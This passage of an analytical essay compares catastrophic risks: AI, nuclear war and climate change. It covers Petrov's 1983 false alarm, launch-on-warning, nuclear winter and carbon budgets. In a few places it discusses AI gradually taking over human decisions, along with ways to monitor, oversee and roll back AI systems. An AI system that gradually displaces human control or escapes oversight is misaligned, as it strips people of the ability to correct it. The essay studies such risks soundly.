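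A planner learns less about reversibility from this two-way split than from the duration scale. A country might rebuild its cities within a generation but never regain its topsoil or fisheries, and "recovers" would describe that outcome poorly. But the split draws attention to collapse, where the difference between a terrible century and a permanent loss is greatest and researchers know little about which would follow.

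### Why probabilities take second place

The Act calls for estimates of likelihood where feasible and credible. Willis and colleagues report such estimates but do not base the comparison on them, for two reasons.

The evidence on these risks is thin. AI has no record of past catastrophes, supereruptions happen roughly once in 15,000 years, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. Surveys of experts can sometimes fill such gaps, but Willis and colleagues doubt that they would work for risks this new or poorly understood. Published estimates vary widely, which supports their doubt. Estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 percent. Experts asked about the collapse of the Amazon rainforest by 2100 under moderate warming gave probabilities from 5 to 95 percent.

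Multiplying such a range by the damage doesn't narrow it. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the expected number of deaths this century is between almost zero and 800 million. The risk from asteroids is easier to estimate, because astronomers can track them and past impacts have left traces in the rocks. An asteroid about 300 metres across, large enough to devastate a country, hits the Earth about once in 100,000 years, so the chance over the next thirty years is roughly 1 in 3,300.

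The other reason is that the six risks arise from such different processes that a single number for each would leave out more than it conveyed. Willis and colleagues instead trace how each catastrophe could unfold, step by step. This shows which steps researchers understand and where somebody could intervene.

They illustrate the method with a severe solar storm, which could knock out electricity grids. Nobody can prevent the storm, but a society could depend less on electricity, at great cost. Grid operators could harden their equipment or install controls that automatically shut the system down after a warning. They could also keep spare high-voltage transformers, which take a long time to make, and governments could store food for the weeks of repair. Each measure works at a different point in the chain of events, and planners can identify all of them without knowing how likely the storm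 is.

Officials still need some idea of likelihood to decide how many transformers to buy. A government cannot work out from a step-by-step account how to divide a budget between asteroids and AI, and officials who reject bad probabilities will probably end up using unstated ones.

### AI, nuclear war and climate change side by side

| | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main consequences | Worsens other catastrophic risks; could destabilize governments, economies and infrastructure, and disempower people | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, possibly billions of indirect ones; losses of hundreds of trillions of dollars | Deaths, disruption and damaged ecosystems; slower economic growth |
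| Likelihood | Deeply uncertain | Negligible to over 80% this century | 2°C of warming likely; over 4°C less than 1% |
| Next decade | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount | Apparently rising | Rising |
| Evidence | Few data and little rigorous modelling | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Good on near-term temperatures, weaker on later decades and tipping points |
| Prevention | Safe and trustworthy systems; a pause until safety protocols exist | Lower tensions; fewer and less powerful weapons | Slower build-up of greenhouse gases |
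| Response and recovery | "Not applicable" | Stocks of food and medicine; plans to keep government running | Expansion of existing measures |

The main uncertainty about nuclear war is whether it will happen. Governments and scientists have studied the weapons since the 1940s and know what a warhead does to a city. A war might last only a few hours, but its indirect effects would go on killing people for years. Willis and colleagues report a scientific consensus that nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction unless the countries fighting it set out to do so.

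The uncertainty about climate change is greatest for the worst outcomes. Willis and colleagues reproduce estimates that add up to a 93 percent chance of more than 2°C of warming this century under current policies and pledges. They regard warming of 2°C as catastrophic for some places and regions but not for the world. It is far less clear how much more warming would cause civilization to collapse, and how.

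Both the likelihood and the form of an AI catastrophe are unclear. Willis and colleagues say that its likelihood depends on human decisions about the systems' safety and use. Similarly, they say that the risk of nuclear war can change rapidly because people control it. In both cases, the assessment treats human decisions mainly as a reason why nobody can forecast the risk. These decisions are also opportunities to avert catastrophe, but the assessment's common set of questions, like the classification schemes, does not cover who would make each decision or when.

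The entry "not applicable" under response and recovery for AI is hard to defend. Willis and colleagues explain it by the uncertainty about how an AI catastrophe would happen and what it would look like. That is a fair reason for having no specific plan, but their first finding about AI is that it makes nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, and they list ways to respond to all three. A stockpile of medicines would be as useful in a pandemic started with the help of AI as in any other. Stored food and a government that can keep working would also help in many unforeseen disasters.

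The assessment's options for intervening before a catastrophe are more useful. They include keeping people in charge of decisions in high-risk fields, monitoring AI systems after release, and preserving the ability to modify a system or return to an earlier version. The last option is a plan for reversibility, and it works only while someone can still switch back without breaking anything that now depends on the new system.

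Willis and colleagues recommend that governments draw up plans for a risk once they have adequate evidence about it, and fund research in the meantime. They add that planners must adapt to uncertainties that research cannot resolve. This matters for AI because, as Collingridge argued about technology in general, good evidence may arrive only after change has become expensive.

### How the assessment treats slow harm

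The Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of "events or incidents", which suggests something that happens on a particular date. Willis and colleagues read the definition more broadly. They include both an asteroid, which could bring catastrophe quickly, and the continued integration of AI into critical infrastructure, which might lead to the collapse of civilization through harms that accumulate slowly. This is compatible with their definition of collapse as relatively rapid, because harms can accumulate for years before a rapid collapse.

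Other definitions are less likely to cover slow harm. A paper submitted to the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Willis and colleagues note that cancer kills about 10 million people every year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, yet the definition does not seem to cover them. They infer that it is meant for new events with a sudden onset, and that it seems to exclude gradual processes such as the continuing harm from climate change. They use the threshold, but only alongside their other measures.

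The thresholds of 10 million deaths and $10 trillion in damage do not by themselves exclude slow-moving risks. At 529,000 deaths a year, climate change would pass 10 million deaths in about 19 years. Most of the economic projections that Willis and colleagues cite put the loss in 2100 at 1 to 2 percent of world output, or $4 trillion to $8 trillion a year. At that rate, the damage would pass $10 trillion within two and a half years. Whether climate change meets the thresholds depends on whether the assessor adds up the harm over many years or counts each flood and heat wave separately.

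Adding up harm over an unlimited number of years would make cancer a global catastrophe too. Willis and colleagues exclude it because civilization has persisted in spite of it. This suggests judging slow harms by whether they are growing and whether institutions could still cope if they continued, rather than by their running total. Cancer at its present rate would not count as a catastrophe under this test, but a steady loss of human control over important decisions might, even if no single year looked much worse than the last.

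In their chapter on climate change, Willis and colleagues also consider a much higher threshold, the death of a quarter of the world's population, or about 2 billion people. They find no published study that suggests a single event on that scale, and judge that even a century of accumulated deaths would fall short. At their upper estimate of 736,000 deaths a year, the total after a century would be about 74 million. They conclude that the warming now projected has a low but not zero probability of threatening civilization.

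The assessment is less sure about the combined effects of climate change. Rising seas, drought or heat might each devastate a region without causing a global catastrophe, but together they might cause one, either directly or by straining the Earth system until a small disturbance could trigger it.

The collapse of the snow crab population in the eastern Bering Sea is a local example of such a combination. More than 10 billion crabs disappeared between 2018 and 2021. Marine heat waves increased how much food each crab needed while an unusually large population was competing for food within a restricted range, and the crabs starved. The fishery, worth about $150 million a year, closed for the 2022 season.

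A climate catastrophe may also come decades after the last chance to prevent it. Willis and colleagues think climate change is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by 2050. But some scientists warn that warming of 2 to 3°C by then could make one unavoidable later in the century, as ice sheets melt and thawing permafrost releases more greenhouse gases.

Some months before the assessment came out, co-author Benjamin Boudreaux compared AI with climate change at a RAND event. RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) reports that he was worried about small harms that get worse over time rather than a sudden event. "Like climate change, AI might be a slow-moving catastrophe," he said, one that weakens the institutions and agency people need to live meaningful lives.

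The comparison works well for accumulation but less well for visibility. Climate scientists have long records of temperature and greenhouse gases, but nobody has a comparable record of how much control people have given up to AI. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests starting one by tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles. He thinks the trend matters more than any single reading, because each decision to delegate may be sensible and there may be no dramatic moment when people lose control.

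### Why some risks feel graver than others

Willis and colleagues also chose their four categories to cover the qualities that affect how people judge a risk. Much of what psychologists know about these qualities builds on work that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein began in the 1970s. They asked people to rate technologies and activities on qualities such as whether those exposed had chosen the risk, then looked for qualities whose ratings tended to rise and fall together. If people who call a hazard uncontrollable usually also call it deadly and unfair, for instance, the three ratings probably reflect one underlying attitude. Most of the ratings fell into two groups, or factors.

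The first factor is *dread*. Willis and colleagues describe a dreaded risk as uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic for the whole world, unfairly distributed, involuntary, increasing, hard to reduce and dangerous to future generations. The second factor, *unknown risk*, covers hazards that are unobservable, unknown to those exposed, new or unfamiliar to science, and delayed in their effects.

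Unknown risk therefore includes much of what makes a slow harm hard to see. According to Willis and colleagues, people generally judge a risk to be greater, and call more strongly for regulation, when it inspires dread and when they believe that experts understand it well. If so, people will tend to worry too little, given its size, about a harm that is invisible, delayed and poorly understood, as the householders below the leaking dam would.

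As a death toll rises, each further increase also produces a smaller reaction, which Slovic calls "psychic numbing." Willis and colleagues repeat his example of the Nobel laureate Albert Szent-Györgyi, who wrote that he would risk his life for one person in trouble but could not multiply one person's suffering by a hundred million. He found himself talking with a smile about the destruction of great cities. People who perceive a high risk may still not act if they lack money, have more pressing concerns, or trust somebody else to deal with it.

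Americans seem to have a fairly good sense of how many people familiar risks kill. Friedman (2014) had 3,000 Americans compare 100 life-threatening risks in pairs, and used the answers to measure how they perceived each risk on nine dimensions. The correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. But these perceptions explained relatively little of what people wanted the government to do. Friedman argues that their priorities mainly reflected views about which victims deserve more protection and where government ought to intervene. The finding is reassuring about familiar dangers, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophes that have never happened, because there is no actual death toll to compare with people's perceptions.

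### What surveys find

RAND has since published a survey on the same risks, *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*. Other polls show how much the ranking depends on the question. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad*, more Americans chose nuclear war as the most concerning of five threats to humanity than chose climate change, a pandemic, AI or an asteroid. A 2023 YouGov poll, cited by Rethink Priorities (2024), let respondents pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war appeared in 55 percent of answers, climate change in 38 percent and AI or robots in 17 percent.

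A list of possible answers can prompt people to choose a danger they had never thought about. Rethink Priorities notes that the Existential Risk Observatory avoided this by asking Americans and Dutch people to name the three most likely causes of extinction in their own words. These answers are better evidence of what people already have in mind, but not of how they would judge a risk after thinking about it.

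AI ranks higher when surveys ask people what they fear. In spring 2026, fears about AI entered the top ten of Chapman University's regular survey of Americans' fears for the first time. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that corrupt government officials came first, another world war second, AI harming the political process third and AI hurting the economy seventh. Climate change ranked below both of these AI fears, but just above AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships.

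The two highest-ranked AI fears are about gradual damage to institutions, much like the damage Boudreaux described. People can evidently fear a slow or poorly understood harm once somebody has named it, so they don't always overlook such harms. But they may still be unable to recognize the harm as it happens or agree on what caused it.

### Grave risks and hard ones

How frightening a risk is differs from how hard it is to manage, although some qualities affect both. A large asteroid could wipe out humanity, but astronomers may be able to calculate its path well in advance, and a space agency would know what it had to deflect. Few people fear heart disease as a threat to civilization, yet doctors are far from eliminating it. A long delay between cause and harm, as in the German council's Cassandra class, can make a risk both less alarming and harder to manage.

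Dread includes a judgement about control, which people can get wrong. They may think a danger is beyond control when a competent agency could reduce it, or feel in control while their options are disappearing. Chapman's survey found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. Marketplace's correspondent could not tell from the data whether familiarity had made them more trusting or they were more optimistic to begin with. If familiarity is the explanation, concern could fall as dependence grows. Boudreaux told RAND that he sometimes treats the convenience of an AI recommendation as a warning sign, and that he writes down his own ideas before asking the model for any.

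## Nuclear war: the false alarm of 26 September 1983

People often imagine nuclear war beginning with one person who has a few minutes to decide. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. He was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 when his computers showed a warning of incoming American missiles. Relations between the two countries were already very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. The United States was also about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which, according to a CIA history of the period, could reach and destroy Soviet command bunkers in under ten minutes.

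### What Petrov saw and reported

Petrov's bunker, Serpukhov-15, received data from satellites that watched the American missile fields for the heat of a launch. The first alarm was a siren and the word "launch" on a large red screen. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalls that he just sat there for a few seconds. A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the computers changed their warning from "launch" to "missile strike". The system gave the alert its highest reliability rating.

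The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. They could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). Radar operators told Petrov that they had seen nothing either, but they would also have seen nothing at the start of a real attack, because Soviet radars could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, at most about 15 minutes before impact.

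Petrov had other reasons for doubt. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, not five. The satellite system had formally entered service only the previous December, and false alarms had happened before. The alert also seemed too clear, because a detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he was not sure anything could have passed them all in those conditions. He telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right.

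He later put the odds at 50-50. At those odds, the right choice depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. His superiors might start a war if he wrongly confirmed an attack, whereas they would lose some minutes of preparation if he wrongly reported a malfunction.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) offers a likely explanation for the alarm. The satellite on watch, a missile field in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line, and high clouds over Montana probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. Soviet engineers had chosen the satellite's low viewing angle to keep out unwanted sunlight, but near the equinox the same angle let in far more of it. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the missile fields from a different direction.

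### Who could have ordered a launch

Petrov could decide what to report, but he had no authority to launch anything. The table follows Podvig's description of the Soviet procedure.

| Stage | Who acted | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite centre | Petrov | Assess the alarm and report |
| Early-warning army, then Air Defence Forces | Two higher command centres | Add their own assessments |
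| General Staff | Duty officer | Validate the alarm and call the leadership |
| Leadership | Probably the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff | Issue a "preliminary command" |
| Leadership, after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil | The same people | Order a launch, or decide against it |

In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connected the system so that an order could get through. It also authorized a reserve command post to order a launch on its own, but only if the post detected nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

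Accounts differ on how close the incident came to war. The BBC reports that Petrov decided not to report the apparent strikes and that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if he had. Podvig thinks the alarm went up the whole chain automatically and Petrov's assessment followed. He finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting, and he calls a catastrophic outcome "extremely unlikely". "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. His view seems to have changed, since the article he wrote with Forden and Postol calls the incident "all but disastrous".

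The main question is whether Soviet leaders would have launched before any warhead exploded. Blair (2014) writes that the Soviet Union had copied the United States' policy of doing so. Chatham House, a research institute in London, believes Soviet leaders would have waited until they were under attack, but still thinks the false alarm could very easily have led to nuclear war.

Podvig's account is the most detailed, and earlier false alarms support it. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. Warning of the simulated Chinese attack reached every higher command centre, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Nobody activated the launch procedure. But Podvig acknowledges that almost no documents about Soviet nuclear accidents are available, so he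 relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. A written procedure is also imperfect evidence of what frightened leaders would have done in the autumn of 1983. Petrov's report probably helped to stop the alarm early, when several later chances to stop it remained.

### The minutes left to a leader

*Launch on warning* means firing missiles because sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. A government can instead launch *under attack*, after the first explosions but before the last, or wait until the attack is over to retaliate.

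The time-for-adaptation formula shows how little time launch on warning leaves. Forden and colleagues estimate that Soviet radars gave up to 15 minutes of warning and that the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. Chatham House cites an estimate that officers would have had 8 to 15 minutes for checks. The leaders' time to think is the warning time minus the full time for checks, 3 minutes to gather the leaders on a call, and 5 minutes to send the order and get the missiles out of their silos. The last two figures are assumptions.

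| Source of warning | Warning | Checks | Call and launch | Time to think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, fast checks | 30 min | 8 min | 8 min | 14 min |
| Satellites, slow checks | 30 min | 15 min | 8 min | 7 min |
| Radar, fast checks | 15 min | 8 min | 8 min | −1 min |
| Any sensor, missile with a 10-minute flight | 10 min | 8 min | 8 min | −6 min |

A leader who wants radar to confirm what the satellites show has to wait until there is no time left. This would explain why Podvig says satellites could give Soviet leaders independent confirmation of an attack but no more time to decide.

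The deadline in these calculations exists only because the leaders plan to launch before the enemy's warheads land. If the alarm is false, waiting does no harm, and the only irreversible step is the leaders' own launch. A government can therefore gain far more time by changing its policy than by improving its sensors.

The United States had a false alarm that left even less room for error. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, learned by telephone one night that the Soviet Union had launched 2,200 missiles. He was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in another call that other warning systems showed nothing. This account comes from the memoirs of the former CIA director Robert Gates, quoted by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. According to the Arms Control Association, Brzezinski had planned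 to recommend immediate retaliation. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow got into the live warning system. Petrov's reasoning that nobody starts a war with five missiles would not have helped, because the simulated attack was as large as a real one might have been.

### The case for and against launch on warning

Supporters of launch on warning argue that it makes a surprise attack pointless. Missiles in silos stay in one place, so an enemy with accurate weapons might destroy most of them and kill the country's leaders before they could order a response. An enemy that expects the silos to be empty when its warheads arrive has less to gain by striking first. The policy matters more to a country with few submarines or mobile launchers.

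Opponents reply that enough weapons would survive anyway. Podvig cites a Soviet document that assumed only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If that is enough to deter an enemy, launching early adds little protection and a great deal of danger, since nobody can undo a mistaken launch.

A made-up example shows why even a good warning system can mislead. Suppose that on an ordinary night the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000, and the system never misses a real attack. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

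0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.01

or about 1 percent. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm is as likely to be genuine as false. Officers then have better reason to believe an alarm, but a false one also becomes more dangerous.

Podvig thinks the poor reliability of Soviet equipment helped, because operators were used to malfunctions and interpreted strange signals as likely malfunctions. If so, a more reliable system could make each remaining false alarm more dangerous, because people would be more likely to believe it.

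Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data about a ballistic missile launch, and a 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig notes that such statements may simply be meant to leave an attacker uncertain. He believes that Soviet planners' reasons for waiting still apply.

### Decisions made years earlier

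If Podvig is right, a government commission probably did more than Petrov to prevent a war in September 1983. In the second half of the 1960s, Soviet missile designers argued over strategy so fiercely that people called the dispute the "small civil war". The commission settled it by recommending hardened silos and retaliation after an attack. At about this time, planners also considered and rejected launch on warning. The commission faced a clear decision, but its members could not have known which crisis their choice would affect.

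Governments also decide in advance how many people can start a war. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Soviet Union sent four submarines to the Atlantic. Lewis and Aghlani (2016) report in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* that all four had authority to launch a nuclear attack without central command. But Blair writes that the Soviet Union avoided such delegation, while successive American presidents gave generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Either way, Podvig shows that control over the submarines was limited, because their crews had nuclear weapons on board and Soviet weapons did not yet have locks that required a code.

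Delegation creates more decision points and makes them harder for outsiders to find. A diplomat who wants to prevent a war knows who the president is, but may not know which admiral can act alone.

Automation could remove the last person from the decision. RAND lists three routes to an accidental nuclear war, including a false signal from Russia's "Dead Hand", which it describes as a system that permits a launch without orders from national leaders. Podvig has found Soviet documents from the 1980s that discuss a fully automatic mode, but they indicate that the leadership did not support it and that the system never operated that way. Similar choices now arise with AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) outlines six hypothetical ways AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons could make escalation more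 likely.

### Are nuclear accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He described these technologies as having parts that interact in ways nobody foresaw ("interactive complexity") and failures that lead to other failures before anyone can intervene ("tight coupling").

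Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied the theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his examples is a back-up that created a new way for a false alarm to happen. The US Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed near the base carrying four hydrogen bombs. If one had exploded and destroyed the base, headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, just as it would have in a Soviet attack.

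Sagan also argued that organizations learn poorly from near misses because people protect themselves and their superiors. Petrov's case fits this argument. His superiors reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook, and he believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat for flawed equipment.

Other researchers are more optimistic about complex organizations. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, back-ups, and a willingness to let the person closest to a problem decide. A Soviet malfunction in the mid-1970s gives their view some support. It sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces, and the staff at all but one recognized the error and ignored the order.

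Kenneth Waltz gave a political version of the optimistic view in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), his debate with Sagan. He argued that leaders who know that a nuclear war could destroy their own country behave very cautiously, whatever the faults of their organizations. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) presents a long series of close calls as evidence against the view, common among nuclear-armed states, that the years since 1945 prove deterrence works.

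The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of war were the same every year, the probability of 80 years without one would be below 5 percent only if that annual chance were above about 3.7 percent (0.963⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05). An annual chance of 1 percent would give a 45 percent probability of 80 years without war, but a 63 percent probability of at least one war in a century. The record is therefore consistent with both a very safe system and a fairly dangerous one, which helps explain why published estimates for this century vary so widely.

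To learn from a close call, it is more useful to count the safeguards that remained when somebody stopped the alarm than to focus on the safeguard that worked, as optimists do, or the failure that came before it, as pessimists do. Several safeguards probably remained in Petrov's case, but in Brzezinski's there may have been little more than the president's own judgement.

### Blast and nuclear winter

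The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 showed the effects of blast, but governments built tens of thousands of warheads before scientists recognized that smoke from a nuclear war might kill more people than the explosions. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war could produce enough smoke to block much of the sunlight. In December 1983, three months after Petrov's false alarm, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a model in which temperatures on the northern continents fell well below freezing. They called the result nuclear winter.

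In such models, burning cities produce black soot, sunlight heats the soot, and the heated air carries it into the stratosphere. No rain falls there to wash the soot out, so it can block sunlight for years. Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson argued in 1986 that the cooling would be much milder than the first models suggested. Later models, which follow the soot for longer, have again found severe effects. Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2007 that 150 million tonnes of soot would cool the Earth's surface by 7 to 8°C on average. Lili Xia and colleagues modelled the effect on food supplies in 2022 and estimated that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

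Critics mainly dispute how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018, a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory led by Jon Reisner simulated a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to have a lasting effect on the climate. Robock and his colleagues replied that the simulation had assumed too little fuel for the fires.

The amount of soot depends roughly on four quantities multiplied together:

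soot aloft = material burned × share that becomes soot × share that reaches the stratosphere × share that stays there

If each quantity could be half or twice its best estimate, the result could range from one-sixteenth to sixteen times the central figure. In 2025 the US National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a study that Congress had requested. It traces the sequence from the choice of targets through fires, smoke and climate to food and society. It finds large gaps in the data and models for this sequence and recommends research to narrow them.

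These gaps make nuclear winter far less visible than blast damage. Nobody can safely test it at full scale, and researchers could measure it only after a nuclear war. The estimates still matter for decisions today, because even a modest chance of global famine means that a nuclear attack could starve the attacker's own population without retaliation.

### A launched missile and an arsenal

A ballistic missile, unlike a bomber, cannot be recalled after launch, but governments can dismantle missiles they have not fired. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted about 12,241 in January 2025, a fall of more than four-fifths. The biggest cuts came soon after the Cold War.

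Nuclear arsenals are still large enough to cause a catastrophe. SIPRI estimated that about 9,600 warheads were in military stockpiles for potential use and that around 2,100 of these were on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. It also warned that the long decline might be ending, because countries were dismantling old warheads more slowly while adding new ones.

The reductions are reversible too. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. Both countries store warheads that they could put back on existing missiles much faster than they could build new ones. Each side also knows less about the other's forces than it once did. Inspections under the treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation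 in 2023.

### Nuclear war on the four criteria

Nuclear war scores very differently depending on whether the criteria apply to the launch decision or to the arsenals and policies behind it. Most opportunities to reduce the risk come long before a launch decision, when no one faces a deadline to act.

| Criterion | Launch decision | Arsenals and policies |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points | Clear if only a few leaders can launch; less clear with delegation | Many, spread over decades of budgets, treaties and alert rules |
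| Visibility | Fast but fallible sensors | Warheads are countable, though less reliably without inspections; nuclear winter is known only from models |
| Time for adaptation | Minutes at most under launch on warning | Years or decades, unless a crisis comes first |
| Reversibility | None once a ballistic missile has left | High, but governments can also rearm |

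## Carbon dioxide and the ozone layer: two harms that build up over decades

A leader can start a nuclear war with one order, whereas the carbon dioxide (CO2) that warms the climate builds up from billions of separate sources, including engines, boilers, power stations, cement kilns and cleared forests. The chemicals that thinned the ozone layer built up in much the same way. Governments have phased out nearly all of those chemicals, but CO2 emissions remain close to the highest level on record.

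### How much one tonne warms the Earth

Warming depends mainly on the total amount of CO2 that people have emitted so far (a stock), rather than on how much they emit each year (a flow). If people halved their yearly emissions, CO2 would keep warming the planet at about half the rate, just as a bath keeps filling when the tap is half closed.

The IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science gives a best estimate of 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The relationship is close to a straight line because two effects roughly cancel out. Each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the last, but the oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of it. The calculation is therefore simple:

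warming = 0.45°C × tonnes emitted ÷ 1,000 billion

- One tonne: 0.45 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = 0.00000000000045°C, or about half a trillionth of a degree.
- One year of world emissions, at 40 billion tonnes: 0.45 × 40 ÷ 1,000 = 0.018°C, or about 0.02°C.
- All emissions from 1850 to 2019, about 2,390 billion tonnes: 0.45 × 2,390 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1.1°C.

No single decision by any emitter settles the outcome of climate change the way a launch order does in a nuclear war. A driver who burns about 430 litres of petrol emits a tonne of CO2. Philosophers dispute whether an emission that small makes a difference to anyone, but the driver certainly cannot avert a catastrophe by leaving the car at home. A company that builds a coal power station emitting 5 million tonnes a year for forty years adds about 0.0001°C of warming. China, the largest emitter, produces roughly three-tenths of the world's CO2. If its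 government could stop all of it overnight, it would avoid about 0.005°C of warming a year.

### Decision points that governments created

Since climate change has no natural decision points, governments have tried to create some. They start from a *carbon budget*, the amount of CO2 that people can still emit before warming reaches a chosen limit. If governments agree that CO2 may add another 0.2°C, and people emit 40 billion tonnes a year, the time until the budget runs out depends on how strongly the climate responds.

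| Warming per 1,000 billion tonnes | Remaining budget | Time at current emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27°C | 741 billion tonnes | 19 years |
| 0.45°C | 444 billion tonnes | 11 years |
| 0.63°C | 317 billion tonnes | 8 years |

The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, estimated in late 2025 that the world could emit about 170 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. That is about four years of emissions at the current rate. This carbon budget is only a rough deadline, and nothing sudden has to happen when it runs out.

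Many governments have also set a net-zero date, by which a country should remove as much CO2 as it emits. The target makes physical sense, because CO2 stops adding to warming roughly when net emissions reach zero, but the date alone doesn't limit total emissions. If a country that emits 100 million tonnes a year cuts its emissions steadily to zero over 25 years, it emits 1,250 million tonnes. If it changes nothing for 20 years and then cuts them steadily to zero over the next five, it emits 2,250 million tonnes and still meets its target.

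Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 deals with this problem by requiring five-year carbon budgets. The government must set each one about twelve years before it begins, with advice from an independent committee and a vote in Parliament. Voters and courts can then identify who chose a budget, when, and whether the country kept to it.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 does something similar for the world, but more weakly. Every five years each country must submit a pledge that goes further than its last one, and all the countries together review their progress. The agreement does not oblige them to fulfil their pledges. Only 13 of the 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline for the latest round of pledges, and the United States left the agreement in January 2026.

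A government that ignores one of these deadlines risks embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, but not the immediate disaster that can follow when an engineer ignores a rising reservoir. Still, the targets have probably had some effect. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. Solar panels and batteries also became far cheaper over those ten years, so the agreement does not explain the whole improvement.

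### From a calculation by hand to proof of the cause

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C. He had no evidence that CO2 was rising. He expected a doubling to take many centuries and thought a warmer climate would be pleasant for people in cold countries.

Regular measurements of CO2 in the air began in 1958, when the American chemist Charles Keeling installed an instrument on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. He found about 315 parts per million, and within a few years his record showed a steady rise. By 2025 the figure was above 425. Chemists could also trace the extra gas to coal and oil. Living plants contain a radioactive form of carbon that has long since decayed in these fuels, and the share of this form in the air was falling as people burned them.

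Scientists then had to show that the gas was causing the warming. Measurements show that the lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere above it has cooled, which is the pattern CO2 would produce. A brighter sun would have warmed both. The IPCC found a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995 and called the influence "unequivocal" in 2021. Researchers can now also estimate how much warming has changed the odds of a single disaster. In the first such study, published in 2004, Peter Stott and colleagues found that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a heat wave like Europe's in 2003.

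Emissions kept rising during this time, and 42 percent of the CO2 that people emitted between 1850 and 2019 came after 1989, according to the IPCC's 2022 volume on cutting emissions. Some companies knew the science well, including the oil company Exxon. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues (2023) found that most of the warming projections Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 proved accurate, although the company publicly cast doubt on climate models.

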